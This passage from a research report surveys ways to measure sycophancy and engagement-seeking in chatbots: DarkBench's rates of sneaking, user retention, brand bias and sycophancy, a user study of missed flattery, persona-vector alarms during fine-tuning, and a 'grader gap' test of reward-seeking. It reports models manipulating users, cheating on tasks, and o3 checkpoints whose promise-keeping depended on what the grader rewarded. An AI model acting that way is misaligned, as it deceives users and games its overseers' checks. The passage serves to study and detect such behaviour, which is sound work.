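If the judge is worse in one domain, even the absolute figure will be wrong. A judge that caught only 40% of flattery in medicine would measure a rise of under 2 points there, and the carry-over would seem to be 13%. This is a realistic danger, because a medical answer may flatter by leaving out a warning, and noticing the omission takes knowledge of pharmacology. Kaplan's judge caught 77% of harmful medical answers from a published set and never flagged a correct one, so his rates of harmful advice are probably too low. A developer should use human labels to measure the judge's catch rate separately in each domain.

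Kaplan reports that his judge added little random noise. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and most of the variation came from the tested models. A consistent judge can still be wrong, however, and his check on accuracy was limited. An AI assistant reviewed 60 replies, and he reviewed only 20 of them himself.

### DarkBench and the patterns users miss

Instead of writing their own tests, developers can use a public benchmark. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, adapted the idea of dark patterns, which are designs that steer users against their own intentions, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. They wrote examples of prompts meant to provoke such behaviour, had language models produce more, and reviewed the results. The 660 prompts cover six categories. The averages across 14 models were:

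| Category | What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to rephrase or summarise it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation or criminal advice | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that it is a person or has feelings | 35% |
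| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Even slight dishonesty to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

These rates come from prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, so they don't show how often users encounter it. They are more useful for comparing versions of one chatbot. User retention is the category closest to an engagement reward, with rates from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. But a companion app would score highly by design, and the rate wouldn't distinguish company that a user values from pressure to stay. The 13% rate for sycophancy shows that one kind of engaging behaviour can be common in models that rarely show another.

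Three LLM judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated every reply, and human experts reviewed the samples. The judges mostly agreed on how the model families compared, but Google's judge found less brand bias in Google's models than the other two did, which may reflect a bias towards related models. Such bias is a particular problem when a developer uses an earlier version of a chatbot to grade a later one. If engagement training has led both versions to treat flattery as ordinary politeness, the earlier one will miss the flattery it is meant to detect. *DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, has since extended the benchmark.

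Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, object that DarkBench uses a language model to judge other language models and so leaves out users. They showed 34 people 11 scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed invented authority, sexual role-play, commercial motives and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and wordiness or took them for normal help, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Some recognised a manipulative reply and still preferred it, because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

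Shi and colleagues' study is small, and its participants read prepared scenarios instead of having their own conversations. Seeing the two replies side by side should have made manipulation easier to spot, so people may miss more of it in ordinary use. This makes user complaints a poor way to detect the habits that training for engagement is most likely to produce. If untrained people overlook flattery, an LLM judge validated by its agreement with them may overlook it too. The results suggest using labellers who know what to look for, or measuring how replies affect people's beliefs and choices.

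### Persona vectors

Checking every stage of training by sampling text takes a lot of compute. Reading the model's internal activity takes less, and it may reveal a change that rarely shows in the output. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), these traits include sycophancy, a tendency to hallucinate and harmful intent. *Nautilus Compass* also reports that the directions can be used to monitor a trait, steer it, predict how fine-tuning will change it and flag the training data responsible.

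Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built an alarm on the same idea. For each of seven traits, including sycophancy, honesty and power-seeking, they wrote five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. They combined each prompt with 30 questions and recorded the activations just before the model began its answer. The trait's direction is

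d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations under the two kinds of prompt and the denominator scales d to length 1. During fine-tuning they stopped every ten steps, ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and the average activation moves from (3, 1) to (4, 2), the reading rises from 2.6 to 4.0. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

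Nghiem and colleagues trained a predictor that uses all seven readings because a single reading was not enough. In two of the four models, harmless training on mathematics pushed the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. In one model, two training runs moved the activations equally far along the main direction, but the model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after one run and 29% after the other.

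They tested it on three datasets not used to build it, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of the model's answers were misaligned. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The alarm missed 1.8% of these, about four, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest, about five. In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it gave a warning by the time misaligned answers passed 6%. This is the strongest record of any alarm described here, but the checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so they amount to far fewer than 468 independent tests.

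The evidence covers broad misalignment after fine-tuning on fixed examples. It doesn't show that the sycophancy reading can predict flattery after training on heart reactions. Nghiem and colleagues also warn that a different architecture, training method or starting point may require recalibration. When they updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, the size of the movement levelled off within ten steps and no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed.

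All this assumes that a direction found before training still means the same thing afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, since directions taken from early in the pretraining of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, still steered its behaviour after all later training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, leaves open whether its map of traits still holds after fine-tuning.

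Kaplan compared the two kinds of measurement by running Nghiem's code on his own models. In a Llama model without a reasoning mode, the internal readings and the answers shifted together. In Qwen, the readings rose steadily with the share of harmful advice. This matched its behaviour with reasoning off, probably in part because Kaplan also took the readings with reasoning off. With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed until the share reached 90%, so whether the readings were an early warning or a false alarm depends on how people use the model. Outsiders can't run this check on a closed model because it requires access to the model's activations.

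### Habit or approval-seeking

Suppose the developer has established that the chatbot became more affectionate in medical conversations. Affection may have become its style, in which case it should persist until someone trains it away. Or the chatbot may have learned to produce whatever it predicts will score well with its grader, the reward model or other system that scores replies. It may then drop the affection in any test that seems to reward plain speech and return to it elsewhere.

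*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, introduces a test that separates the two. The researchers fine-tune a model on invented articles, papers and textbook passages written as though some claim about the grader were true. Stating the claim in the prompt would be simpler, but they use fine-tuning because the model might distrust the prompt.

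One such claim proves little. If a model reads that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too, or the documents may just have brought them to mind. The researchers therefore train two copies. In one copy's documents, the grader likes list comprehensions and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. The result is

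grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (share when the grader dislikes them)

In an example with invented numbers, a model that has learned comprehensions as a style might use them 70% of the time in both copies, a gap of zero. A model that seeks approval might use them 85% of the time in one copy and 15% in the other, a gap of 70 points. A model that follows the developer instead would have a negative gap.

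To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models whose tendencies they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Because even the unmodified model had a gap, the size of a gap means little without a baseline. The gap moved much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 with a weaker tendency to cheat. The researchers also trained three models to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and on short Python tasks the measure correctly identified the authority each model was trained to please.

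They then tested successive checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Late in training, its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more than they had earlier.

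Højmark and colleagues distinguish approval-seeking from reward hacking, because a model can cheat out of habit without representing a grader, and an approval-seeker can behave well when it expects good behaviour to score well. The "bye" habit of Meta's assistant could be either, and counting farewells wouldn't show which.

The test would need adapting for an engagement-trained chatbot, because the published experiments separate what the grader rewards from what the user wants, whereas a heart is both the user's reaction and the reward. The invented documents would have to distinguish what users ask for from what earns a heart, for example by claiming that people want plain medical answers but affectionate ones score higher. If affection in medical replies rose and fell with that claim, the chatbot would be seeking the score. If affection stayed the same, and a separate check showed that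 the chatbot had learned what the documents said, a trained style would be the likelier explanation.
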